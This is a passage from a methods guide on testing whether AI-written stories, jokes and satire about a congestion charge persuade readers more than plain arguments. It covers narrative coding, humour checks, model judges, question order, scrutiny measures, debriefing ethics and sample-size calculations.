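- **Event sequencing:** how far the text arranges events in time.
- **World making:** how far it builds a setting, real or invented.
- **Suspense:** how far it makes readers wait for what will happen.
- **Curiosity:** how far it leaves them wondering about something that has already happened.
- **Surprise:** how far it makes them revise what they thought they knew.

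The students often disagreed about what counted as a story. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they disagreed consistently, with some always stricter than others. So the average of several people's ratings is a better check than one person's yes or no. Seven readers could rate the story and the argument about the congestion charge on all six features, and the tester could require a gap between the two of, say, 1.5 points on agency and event sequencing.

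Software can do some of this work. Nabhani and colleagues trained small language models on the students' answers. The model trained on the spread of answers classified 109 of 124 new texts correctly, compared with 101 for a model trained only on the majority answer. The two models also differed in their underlying design. The trained models did better than Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from 2024 that had not been given this training. The trained models learned from Reddit comments, so a tester would have to check them on short fiction before using them.

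The researchers then applied their software to 963,253 comments. On ChangeMyView, posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. A one-standard-deviation increase in how story-like a comment was corresponded to 57% higher odds of a delta. Only about 1.1% of comments earned one, so this is roughly a rise to 1.8%. Curiosity had the strongest link (82% higher odds), followed by suspense (16%), event sequencing (6%) and agency (3%). The direction of the link with surprise depended on how the researchers recorded it. More surprise went with slightly lower odds, but when they recorded surprise only as present or absent, its presence went with 51% higher odds.

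These are correlations. The researchers adjusted for comment length and for differences between users, but people may tell stories when they have relevant experience, and the experience, rather than the story, may persuade readers. Earlier studies of the same forum found little or no link between stories and deltas. Testers have reason to record each story's individual features, because a story about the charge can have a heroine and a clear sequence of events but give readers nothing to wonder about. Such a story would be a poor test of storytelling at its best.

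### Checking that a joke is funny

Researchers cannot assume that a text they meant to be funny is funny. Miczo and Zhao describe a meta-analysis of 80 experiments in which people generally found the humorous material funnier, but by widely varying amounts. Material based on an established theory of humour did better. One such theory explains laughter by incongruity, and others by a release of tension or a feeling of superiority over someone. The parking ticket joke relies on incongruity, since a car cannot be both parked and moving. Researchers can name one of these techniques in the prompt, which also makes it easier to say what kind of humour the test covered.

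Miczo and Zhao's own review of 47 articles found that checks were far from universal. Only 24 used people's reactions to confirm that the humour had worked, and 14 tested the material beforehand. Most of the 47 asked how funny or amusing the material was. That question can mix up four reactions, which the satire about the historic traffic jam shows:

| Reaction | Question for readers | A reader who stops here |
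|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Was this meant to be funny? | Sees a joke but doesn't get it |
| Understanding | Who or what is it making fun of? | Gets the joke but finds it feeble |
| Enjoying | How funny was it? | Laughs but still opposes the charge |
| Agreeing | Do you agree with its point? | |

Only one of the 47 articles measured understanding, and three measured agreement. A test of satire needs to measure all four responses, because readers can enjoy a piece and still mistake its target. The responses do not always come in order, since people can laugh at a joke they only half understand.

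The tester should set the passing mark in advance and reject failed texts before the main test, but should not remove people from the main test because they didn't laugh. Supporters of the charge will probably find jokes in its favour funnier than opponents will. If the tester keeps only those who laughed, the humorous group will contain a larger share of supporters than the argument group, and the humorous piece will seem persuasive even if it changed nobody's mind.

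### What models can screen

Paying people to read 30 drafts in each of four formats is expensive, so testers will want models to read some of the drafts. A *model judge* rates a text, for instance on how funny it is. A *simulated reader* plays the part of a person and reports whether the text has changed that person's mind.

Model judges are useful for detecting large differences in humour and suspense. Li and colleagues compared a small OpenAI model's ratings of both, from 0 to 100, with those of ten native English speakers. When the model scored two passages less than 10 points apart, its scores barely predicted which one people would rate higher. Agreement was much better above 20 points. In a second study, people chose which of two continuations, scored more than 20 points apart by the model, was closer to a human original. The model agreed with the majority of five people in 82% of cases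 for suspense and 72% for humour, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a judge can discard the ten least funny jokes out of 30, but it can't reliably pick the best one.

Models can also check simpler things: whether a draft includes every claim on the list, whether two drafts are nearly the same, and whether the unrelated story mentions traffic. People should verify a sample of these checks too.

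Simulated readers are much less reliable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on real opinions from ChangeMyView. For each opinion, the models saw one reply that had changed the poster's mind and, separately, one that had not. They had to play the poster and say whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, narrowly did best.

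The models' errors could be particularly harmful in a test of stories. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. The figure for people is imprecise because it is based on about 60 replies. People also responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models responded better to ones that stayed close to the original post. A simulated panel with these biases might reject Dina's story and keep the leaflet.

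Adding more models does not solve the problem, because the eight agreed with one another considerably more than with people. The wording of the task matters too. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight predicted a change of mind less often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrong predictions of a change of mind fell from 38% to 9% of all answers, while wrong predictions of no change rose from 8% to 38%.

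More elaborate simulations may do better. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks a set of connected beliefs and updates them after each message. A model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for resembling a human's, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary model told to play a person. But a high score from another model is weak evidence, and the simulation covers arguments in conversation rather than fiction or jokes. Moore and colleagues also found that changing the simulated reader changed which leading models ranked as the best persuaders. If a tester used a simulated reader to pick the final texts, the choice could reflect the simulator's quirks, and the main experiment might leave out the story that would have moved people most.

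## Measuring attitude change and lowered scrutiny

Once the texts about the congestion charge are ready, the tester has to decide what to ask readers. Attitude change and scrutiny need separate measures, and the order of the questions matters because each one can affect later answers.

### What to ask, and in what order

This order protects the most important answers:

| When | Question or task | Reason for its place |
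|---|---|---|
| A week or more before | Support for the charge (0–100), among questions on other topics | Makes the comparison more precise without pointing to the text |
| Straight after reading | The same support question | It is the main outcome, so no other question should come first |
| Next | "How sure are you of that answer?" | It refers to the answer just given |
| Next | A chance to give part of a £1 bonus to a campaign for the charge | People who have just promised support may feel obliged to give |
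| Next | "Would you sign a petition for the charge?" | It comes after the donation for the same reason |
| Next | Whether specific statements are true, such as "The fees would pay for night buses" | A list of facts could remind people of the arguments |
| Next | Thoughts while reading, then questions about the text and its writer | These reveal the purpose of the study |
| Weeks later | The same support question | Shows whether the effect lasted |

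Readers' attitudes to the charge may not follow from their beliefs about it. One reader may accept every fact about the charge but oppose it because she drives to work. Another may support it out of sympathy for Dina, the passenger stuck behind forty cars, and remember none of the facts. The belief questions should include some statements that appear in none of the texts, because people who liked a text may agree with anything favourable to the charge.

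Asking about confidence can separate people who give the same answer to the support question for different reasons. Two people may both answer 50, one because she has no idea and the other because she has weighed the charge and finds the case evenly balanced. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer examine how different ways of resisting a message affect people's certainty and their intention to act, so a text could change either one even if it leaves the average attitude unchanged.

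The share of people who change sides is worth reporting alongside the average change in attitude. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with a version of ChatGPT. Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% of people reversed their view. Among people who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, agreement fell by an average of 0.86 points and 22.1% reversed their view. A tester has to set the cutoff for a reversal before seeing the data, because the share depends on it.

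Researchers can guard against polite agreement by measuring whether people will make some sacrifice, such as time or privacy. Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker asked for a small one in *Strategic Storytelling*, their experiments on putting facts into stories. According to *Facts and stories* (2019), 293 people read about an invented flu medicine and could give their email address to learn more. When the facts were strong, 34% gave it after reading the facts alone, but only 18% after reading them in a story. If the study's four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 2 to 30 percentage points, because yes-or-no measures are imprecise in small samples.

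### Asking about the charge beforehand

Someone who has just rated a congestion charge and then reads about a woman whose bus is stuck in traffic can guess why she is reading it. An argument for the charge reveals its purpose anyway, so the earlier question probably does more damage to the story. With invented numbers:

| Persuasive effect | Asked beforehand | Not asked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
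| Argument | 6 | 7 |
| Story | 3 | 6 |
| Format effect | −3 | −1 |

A tester who surveyed everyone beforehand would conclude that the story was much less persuasive than the argument, even though the questionnaire caused most of the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much the earlier question distorts results in ordinary survey experiments. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no sign of bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans and found effects about 20% smaller when researchers measured the outcome more than once (95% interval 12% to 29%). In the three experiments that gave different groups different information, the earlier question also cut standard errors by 31%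 to 48%.

The trade depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 5 points and the earlier question reduces it to 4, an error of 1 point. If the standard error is 2 points without the question and 1.2 with it, the typical total error with the question is

√(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.6

which is better than 2. With four times as many people, the standard errors halve to 1 and 0.6. The total error with the question is now about 1.2, so leaving it out would be slightly better.

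Jordan and colleagues' experiments used question wordings and short pieces of information, so they don't show how much the question would weaken a story's effect. Three precautions are sensible.

One way to measure attitude change is to ask for people's attitudes in a separate survey before they read the text. In *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories*, Schreiner, Appel and colleagues asked students for their attitudes at least a week before giving them stories to read. People who drop out between the surveys make the sample less representative, but they can't bias the comparison between groups if the computer assigns texts only to those who return.

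Another option is to add filler questions. Schreiner and colleagues mixed their 20 attitude questions with 20 on unrelated topics. Fillers can hide which topic matters, but a few minutes of them won't make people forget the earlier question. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the two measurements within a survey, and effects were, if anything, slightly smaller when the measurements were further apart. The extra questions seem to do little harm. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases its conclusion on five surveys of 15,159 people.

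The third precaution is to leave the earlier question out for a random quarter of each group. If the format effect is about the same in this quarter as in the rest, the question probably didn't bias the result seriously. If it differs a lot, the tester should rely on the result from the people who weren't asked the question, although it will be less precise.

Having each person read both the story and the argument costs less, but the first text can affect answers given after the second, which is called carryover. Suppose the argument adds 7 points of support and the story adds 5, and the effects last and add up. After the first text, the people who read the story are 2 points behind those who read the argument. After the second, both groups have gained 12 points and the difference is 0. Averaging the two rounds gives a format effect of −1, half the true size.

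A test that finds no carryover is weak grounds for keeping the second round. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove that under mild conditions such a test has less power than the ordinary test of the effect. In one demonstration, they added a carryover effect to real data and the test missed it. They recommend explaining why carryover should be equal in both orders and reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Equal carryover would be hard to justify for the congestion charge, so each person should read only one text about it.

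### What went through readers' minds

In *thought listing*, people write down the thoughts they had while reading, one to a box. The instruction should be neutral, because a request for objections will produce some that nobody had until the tester asked. Coders who don't know the purpose of the study then sort the thoughts. Readers of Dina's story might write these:

| Thought | Code |
|---|---|
| "A fifth less traffic? Says who?" | Objection to the claim |
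| "Night buses would be handy." | Support for the claim |
| "I hope she doesn't get into trouble for being late." | Plot or characters |
| "The council must have paid for this." | Suspicion of the source |
| "It's only a story." | Message discounting |

At least two coders should sort the same sample of thoughts, and the tester should report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Counting only objections would miss the last two kinds of resistance. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, distinguish eight strategies people use to resist political persuasion, and complain that researchers have often treated resistance as just counterarguing.

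A story also gives people more to write about. If there are three boxes, a reader who first lists two thoughts about Dina has room for only one of their two objections to the charge. The story would then seem to suppress counterarguing when thoughts about it had only taken up the space. Offering plenty of boxes helps, as does a second request for thoughts about the charge itself, but the request needs a trial run. Schreiner and colleagues reworded the usual instructions to focus people on the part of the story that contained the arguments. Most participants didn't do what was intended, and the researchers left the results out.

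Asking people to list their thoughts can itself change their attitudes. Walter and Cohen, in *When less is more and more is less*, varied the instructions for listing thoughts after people read a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide. Among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, producing as many as seven counterarguments made the testimonial less persuasive. The task could also make a testimonial more persuasive, since someone who struggles to think of seven objections may decide there isn't much to object to.

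This is why the support question comes before the thought listing. The political scientist Diana Mutz used the same order in experiments on how mass opinion influences voters, but she notes that people might then list thoughts that justify the answer they have just given. A tester can check for this by having a small random group list their thoughts first.

Language models can help with the coding. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a model read participants' conversations two at a time and choose the more argumentative one, with about 30 comparisons for each conversation. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turned these choices into scores. If two conversations have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the judge picks the first is

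1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so a lead of one point means that the judge picks it 73% of the time. They scored dismissiveness separately. People who had read the strong warning about bias wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they had become more dismissive. For thought lists, the tester would need to remove names such as Dina, which would tell the judge who had read the story, and have people check a sample of the choices.

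### Rating scales and planted errors

Readers can also rate statements about the text from 1 to 7. Each scale measures something related to scrutiny, but none measures scrutiny itself:

| Scale | Example for the congestion charge | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | "I could picture the bus and the cars in front of it." | Whether the reader also checked the reasons |
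| Message discounting | "The writer was only joking." | Whether the text will have an effect later |
| Perceived intent to persuade | "The writer wanted to change my mind about the charge." | Whether the reader resisted |

Schreiner and colleagues used a short transportation scale with six items on attention, feeling and imagery. Scores were higher for stories in their normal order (4.71) than for the same stories with the paragraphs scrambled (4.14). The scale is less useful for comparing a story with an argument, because an argument may have no scene to picture. The question about intent should come near the end, because people learn from it that the text may have had a hidden purpose.

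Planted errors test what readers can catch. Each text might say that the charge is £6 a day and that someone who drives in on five days pays £36 a week, when the correct figure is £30. Afterwards, people see the text again and mark any sentence they think contains a mistake. The tester has to count wrongly marked sentences as well as errors found:

| Readers | Errors marked | Correct sentences marked | Difference |
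|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Story, more trusting readers | 45% | 5% | 40 |
| Story, less able to spot errors | 30% | 20% | 10 |

In the second row, readers mark fewer errors and fewer correct sentences than the argument's readers do. They tell the two apart equally well but are less inclined to mark anything. Green and Brock's false-note task counted the circles people drew, so it can't distinguish this pattern from the one in the third row. Planted errors should be shown to a separate group of readers, because a reader who notices the £36 error may trust the rest of the text less.

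### Crossing format with the strength of the reasons

The strongest test of lowered scrutiny compares strong and weak versions of each text, as in the second leaf-blower example. For the congestion charge, the reason in the strong version might be that traffic would fall by a fifth, and in the weak version that the fees would pay for new signs at the city boundary. Both reasons can be true, and both should favour the charge.

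A separate panel has to confirm that the arguments in the strong and weak versions differ in quality. Schreiner and colleagues had students rate 12 reasons for each of four claims, then kept the three best and the three worst, which averaged 5.23 and 2.20 on a seven-point scale. The strong version shouldn't include a weak reason as filler, because adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive in the experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*.

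Suppose the persuasive effects, in percentage points, are these:

| Format | Strong reasons | Weak reasons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | +8 | +2 | 6 |
| Story | +6 | +4 | 2 |

The gap is 6 points for the argument and 2 for the story. The difference between these gaps, called the *interaction*, is 4 points. If both versions of the story have the same plot, its general appeal raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the gap. But the interaction is less precise than either gap because it combines four averages instead of two.

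Krause and Rucker ran this test with 397 American adults and an invented phone called the Moonstone, described as surviving a fall of either 30 feet or 3 feet. With facts alone, the strong phone's average rating was 7.5 out of 10 and the weak one's was 4, according to MediaPost's *Surprise*. In a story, the ratings were 6.82 and 7, so the difference between them disappeared. A second experiment with 389 people gave similar results. Escalas (2007) found a related pattern in advertising, where weak arguments did less harm when people imagined themselves in a story about the product.

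The Moonstone story may have done more than hide the facts, however. Dan uses the phone to call for help after Amelia falls on a mountain, which gives readers a new reason to want the phone, whatever its specifications. That could explain why the weak phone did so much better, but it doesn't as easily explain why the strong phone did slightly worse.

A finding by Schreiner and colleagues fits less well with lowered scrutiny. In their stories, characters discussed subjects such as tuition fees or the health effects of smoothies. Strong reasons persuaded the 82 students only slightly more than weak ones (3.74 against 3.51 on a seven-point scale). But when the stories were told in their normal order, the strength of the reasons mattered most to the most absorbed readers. If absorption prevented people from judging reasons, their strength should have mattered least to these readers.

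That study had no plain-argument version, so nobody knows whether the stories shrank the gap. The researchers also measured absorption rather than assigning readers to different levels of it. The conflict with the Moonstone results may arise because Schreiner and colleagues put all the reasons in one paragraph. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, found that clustering arguments in a story makes readers think about them more without making the story less absorbing. A tester should therefore record whether the reasons in Dina's story are grouped together or mentioned in passing, and ideally test both.

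### When a smaller gap has another cause

A gap can also shrink because readers missed the reasons or misunderstood the text. All four explanations below reduce it from 6 points to 2:

| What happens to readers of the entertaining text | Strong reasons | Weak reasons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check the reasons less | +6 | +4 | 2 |
| A third take in the reasons and judge them as usual; the rest miss them but move 5 points out of sympathy for Dina | +6 | +4 | 2 |
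| A third respond as usual; the rest dismiss the text and don't move | +2.7 | +0.7 | 2 |
| Two thirds respond as usual; a third think the satire attacks the charge and move equally far the other way | +2.7 | +0.7 | 2 |

The last two patterns stand out because the text persuades less in both, whichever reasons it contains. The first two produce the same scores. In the second, most readers have no reasons in mind to judge, and the rest are no less careful in judging them.

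Recall questions can help separate them. Readers could pick the reasons they read from a list that also includes reasons the text never mentioned. If readers of the story and the argument remember the reasons equally well and the gap still shrinks, lowered scrutiny becomes a more likely explanation. If story readers remember less, the result is ambiguous, because people also forget reasons they didn't think about. For satire, the tester also needs to ask readers whom the writer was mocking.

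The text affects who remembers the reasons, so the tester shouldn't drop people who forgot them, just as the tester shouldn't drop people who didn't laugh at a joke. Jordan and colleagues give the same warning about dividing people by how well they noticed changes in their own answers.

A better check is to tell a random half of readers beforehand that they will have to judge the reasons. Suppose the gap for the story is 6 points among these readers and 2 among the others. Then the reasons were clear enough to judge, and the other readers weren't judging them. If the gap is 2 in both groups, the story may have buried the reasons, and the tester should rewrite it before concluding anything about scrutiny.

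### Why mediation analysis does not settle the cause

Researchers can use mediation analysis to test whether a story persuades by reducing objections. They multiply the story's effect on objections by the link between objections and attitudes. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first number but not the second.

Suppose half the participants already favour the charge and half oppose it, and neither text changes anyone's mind:

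| Participants | Objections to the argument | Objections to the story | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in favour | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Already opposed | 3 | 2 | 40 |

The story reduces everyone's objections by one. Within each format, people with two fewer objections score 30 points higher, or 15 points per objection. A mediation analysis would therefore estimate that the story raised support by 15 points by reducing objections. Since total support didn't change, it would also estimate that something else about the story lowered support by 15 points, but neither effect exists.

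Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would remove the error in this example, but real measures of those attitudes are imperfect, and other differences, such as trust in the council, can affect both objections and support. Question order is also a problem, because if people report their attitude before listing their thoughts, the attitude may have shaped the thoughts.

Results can also vary between audiences. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that the same narrative produced different patterns of indirect effects across three samples, involving transportation and counterarguing.

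To find out whether lowered scrutiny causes persuasion, the tester has to change scrutiny directly, as the instruction to judge the reasons does. The case for a causal link is much stronger if this instruction makes readers of a weak story raise more objections and agree less, but has no effect on people who read an unrelated story. The instruction may also spoil readers' enjoyment or make them suspicious of the writer, so this result wouldn't prove the link. Using several methods, such as warning readers about the source or giving them more time to think, makes it less likely that one side effect explains the result.

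### Asking again weeks later

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) criticises the field for treating persuasion mainly as a short-term change in attitudes. Results for AI conversations and comedy suggest that a format's advantage may not last, and a follow-up after about a month would show whether it does. The follow-up should repeat the support question and include the control groups, because news about traffic can change everyone's views in the meantime.

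Not everyone will return for the follow-up, so the tester has to compare the same people at both times. Suppose a story's effect straight after reading is 6 points across everyone but 4 points among those who later return, and a month later it is 2 points. Half the effect remains among the people who returned, though comparing 2 points with the full group's 6 would suggest only a third. The tester should also compare dropout between groups. If opponents of the charge leave the story group more often than the argument group, the story's effect will seem to have lasted better than it did. An invitation to "a short survey on local issues" is less likely to cause this than one that mentions the charge.

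### Consent, debriefing and correction

Participants should know before they agree that they may read persuasive or inaccurate material, that they can stop at any time, and that they will learn the full purpose afterwards. The tester doesn't have to say which texts are persuasive or inaccurate. If telling participants that an AI may have written the text would change the result, the ethics committee has to approve withholding that information.

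The easiest way to avoid misleading people is to use true claims, and the strong-and-weak test allows this because a weak reason can be accurate but trivial. An invented product such as the Moonstone also doesn't leave people with false beliefs about anything they can buy, though it can't be used to measure how a story changes an existing political opinion.

If a text contains false claims or planted errors, the debriefing should name each one, give the correct information and say who wrote the text. A general statement that "some information was inaccurate" is not enough. Anyone who leaves early should receive the debriefing too. The tester can then ask about the false claims again and explain further to anyone who still believes them.

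The effect of a correction may also fade, so a tester who has used false claims should check later whether the debriefing worked. Ecker et al. (2020) compared narrative and non-narrative corrections and varied the delay before testing, because the story format might help only in the short term.

Correcting false claims on the first day interferes with measuring persuasion later, because it changes the belief the tester wants to follow. But waiting a month leaves participants misinformed, perhaps while they vote or talk to friends. The tester should therefore use only true claims in the follow-up part of the study, and correct false ones the same day. Participants who read true texts still need to be debriefed about the texts' purpose, but this can wait until the follow-up if they have agreed to that.

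Wardle and colleagues raise two further risks. People who resist an attempt to change their minds may end up holding their original view more firmly, and an average can hide this. What participants write may also contain personal details, so even thought lists about a bus journey need checking for names, workplaces and illnesses before anyone shares the data.

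## Choosing a meaningful effect size and a sample to detect it

Suppose the test finds that Dina's story raises support for the congestion charge by 2 percentage points (pp) less than the plain argument does. Whether that difference matters depends on what someone will do with the result. Before collecting data, the tester has to decide how large a difference would change a decision, then recruit enough people and prepare enough texts to detect a difference of that size.

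### Why significance and Cohen's labels are not enough

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, which by convention means less than 5% of the time. This depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the effect. Under the assumptions used for the sample sizes below, two studies of the story might turn out like this:

- With 50,000 people per group, an advantage of 0.3 pp over the argument is significant (p = 0.008), though few decisions would depend on it.
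- With 100 people per group, an advantage of 4 pp is not significant (p = 0.12), though it is about two thirds of the entire effect of GPT-4o's 200-word messages.

Looking only at significant results can also create false patterns. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people, which tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 pp on a 0–100 scale. Four of the 59 results for this measure were significant on their own. Two of those were about ten times the size of the average, one at nearly −0.5 points and the other at more than +0.5. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those four results, theorists might have looked for features of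 the advertisements or the campaign to explain them.

Another common shortcut is to use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for standardised effects, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, these are differences of 6, 15 and 24 pp, and the AI models' 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters would fall below Cohen's value for a small effect. The label for a given difference also depends on the standard deviation, as any *d* does.

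The psychologist Daniël Lakens recommends setting thresholds in the scale's own units. In his textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, he explains that a threshold set in *d* has to be converted using the standard deviation in the new data, which slightly biases the test.

### How much difference the wording usually makes

The best general benchmark comes from *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), which reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a message, such as with and without humour. The median of the 30 average differences was r = 0.10, which is about d = 0.2, or 6 percentage points if the standard deviation is 30.

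O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals. A confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies, while a prediction interval shows where the effect in the next similar study probably lies. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included zero. Four of the comparisons are especially relevant here, converted to points with a standard deviation of 30:

| Comparison | Average r | Average difference (pp) | 95% prediction interval (pp) |
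|---|---|---|---|
| Story or non-story | 0.067 | +4 | −6 to +15 |
| Humorous or not | 0.119 | +7 | −19 to +35 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.190 | +12 | −5 to +29 |
| More or less evidence | 0.225 | +14 | +2 to +26 |

The humour figures come from Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the average is not new evidence. The prediction interval shows that this average is a poor guide to any particular joke, since a new comic piece could plausibly be much more or much less persuasive than its plain version. Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken grouped studies by one feature of the message or the audience, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included zero.

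These figures describe differences between two persuasive messages, so, as O'Keefe and Hoeken stress, a small one doesn't mean that either message is weak.

Political advertisements offer a benchmark for the whole effect of a message. In the 2016 experiments, the average effect on people's intended vote was 0.7 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. American campaigns have also tested many of their own advertisements in survey experiments. In these tests, the average advertisement for 2020 races below the presidency changed vote choice by about 1.5 pp, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a 2024 article by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues.

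If a story beat an argument by 2 percentage points, that advantage would be larger than the entire effect of a typical political advertisement in a survey. But views on a congestion charge are probably easier to change than a vote. Effects also tend to be much smaller outside surveys. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters in American general elections.

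### A threshold for each decision

The *smallest effect of interest* is an effect size, fixed before anyone sees the data, below which a result would change no decision. There is no standard value for tests of persuasion by AI, and different decisions need different thresholds. These are proposals:

| Decision | What to measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do argument-only tests understate the model? | Entertaining text minus the best plain argument | +2 pp | It is about a third of the effect of GPT-4o's short messages, and close to the 2.3 pp gained by telling models to use facts |
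| Does the model match or beat skilled writers? | Model's texts minus professionals' texts in the same format | 2 pp in either direction | It is a little less than the 2.5 pp between random members of the public and tournament winners |
| Does scrutiny fall? | Strong–weak gap for the argument minus the gap for the entertaining text | Half the argument's gap | Readers would then respond only half as much to the quality of the reasons |
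| Does the effect last? | Entertaining text minus its active control, a month later | +2 pp | It is a third of an initial effect of 6 pp; GPT-4o's short messages kept about half |

The thresholds above are for deciding whether a test of a model has missed an important effect. People with other purposes could reasonably choose other values. A campaign choosing between two finished texts might use whichever did better, even by half a point. A regulator might care about an effect of 1 pp if a platform could show the stories to millions of people.

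Lakens describes several ways to justify a threshold, including comparing costs and benefits. In his example, researchers calculated that cognitive training for older drivers was worth its cost if it reduced their risk of a collision by at least 25%. A company could similarly estimate how much persuasion a new safeguard would have to prevent to justify its cost, although a changed opinion is much harder to price than a car accident.

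Another method is to ask people whether they have noticed a change. In a study of mood that Lakens co-authored, people who said their mood had changed "a little" had scores that moved by just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This method works well for treatments meant to make people feel better, but poorly for persuasion through entertainment, where the worry is partly that readers won't notice their views changing.

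For a replication, the tester can base the threshold on what the original study could have detected. Uri Simonsohn proposed using the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For the Chris Rock experiment, which had about 51 students per version, that is about 0.3 standard deviations, or 9 percentage points if the standard deviation is 30. A replication that ruled out an effect this large would contradict a claim based on the original experiment, but a company could still care about an effect of 3 percentage points.

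Many researchers start from the effect they expect instead. Dalmiere and colleagues based their sample on an effect of d = 0.33, which they had calculated from an earlier experiment on personalisation. For a 95% chance of detecting some difference among five groups, they needed 731 people, or about 146 per group. Groups of that size may suit a study that expects a large effect, but under the assumptions below, they would give a test only about a 16% chance of detecting a difference of 2 pp between two formats.

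### How many people to recruit

A study's *power* is its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. The usual target is 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² × (1 − ρ²) / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of attitudes, ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after reading, and δ is the smallest effect of interest. The 7.85 comes from combining 80% power with a 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, a difference of 2 pp requires

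n = 2 × 7.85 × 900 × 0.36 / 4 ≈ 1,270

people in each group. Halving the threshold to 1 pp quadruples the number to about 5,090. The earlier survey question also makes a large difference:

| Smallest effect of interest | No earlier question | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pp | 1,570 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 2 pp | 3,530 | 2,260 | 1,270 |
| 1 pp | 14,130 | 9,040 | 5,090 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible when people answer the same question twice within a few minutes, but it may be lower if they answer a week apart. A pilot study in which 200 people answer the question twice, with the planned delay between answers, would be enough for a rough estimate of both the correlation and the standard deviation.

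The follow-up needs its own sample size calculation. If the correlation falls to 0.7 after a month, the study needs about 1,800 people per group to detect an effect of 2 percentage points then. If only 70% of people return, the study has to start with about 2,570 per group.

### How many texts to write

These calculations assume the tester only wants to know about the particular texts in the test. To draw conclusions about the model's stories in general, the tester has to treat the texts, like the readers, as a sample.

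*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) shows how much texts of the same type can differ in persuasiveness. The study tested 336 arguments on 12 British policy issues, using 14 kinds of rhetoric for and against each policy. British survey participants saw pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one. Appeals to authority did best on average, and metaphors and personal attacks did worst. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same kind than among the averages for different kinds. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for a sugar tax and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day.

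They then tested the strongest and weakest arguments on 6,600 new people, who each read arguments for both sides and said whether they supported the policies. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher when the arguments in favour were strong and those against were weak than when the strengths were reversed.

Suppose the effects of individual stories about the charge have a standard deviation of 2 pp around their average, and the arguments vary by the same amount. If each format has *m* texts and *n* readers, the standard error of the format effect is

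√(2 × (σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n + τ² / m))

where τ is the spread between texts. More readers shrink the first part but not the second. With 1,270 readers per format, an estimate of −2.0 pp has these 95% intervals:

| Texts per format | 95% interval (pp) | Readers per format for 80% power to detect 2 pp |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions limited to the texts tested | −3.4 to −0.6 | 1,270 |
| 10 | −4.2 to +0.2 | No number is enough |
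| 20 | −3.9 to −0.1 | 5,910 |
| 50 | −3.6 to −0.4 | 1,850 |
| 100 | −3.5 to −0.5 | 1,510 |

With ten texts per format, the result no longer rules out an effect of zero. Recruiting more readers helps only a little, because even an unlimited number would give the test only 61% power. Using fifty texts per format solves most of the problem and leaves about 37 readers per text. Writing another 40 stories with a model takes little effort, but checking their claims and whether they work as stories takes more time.

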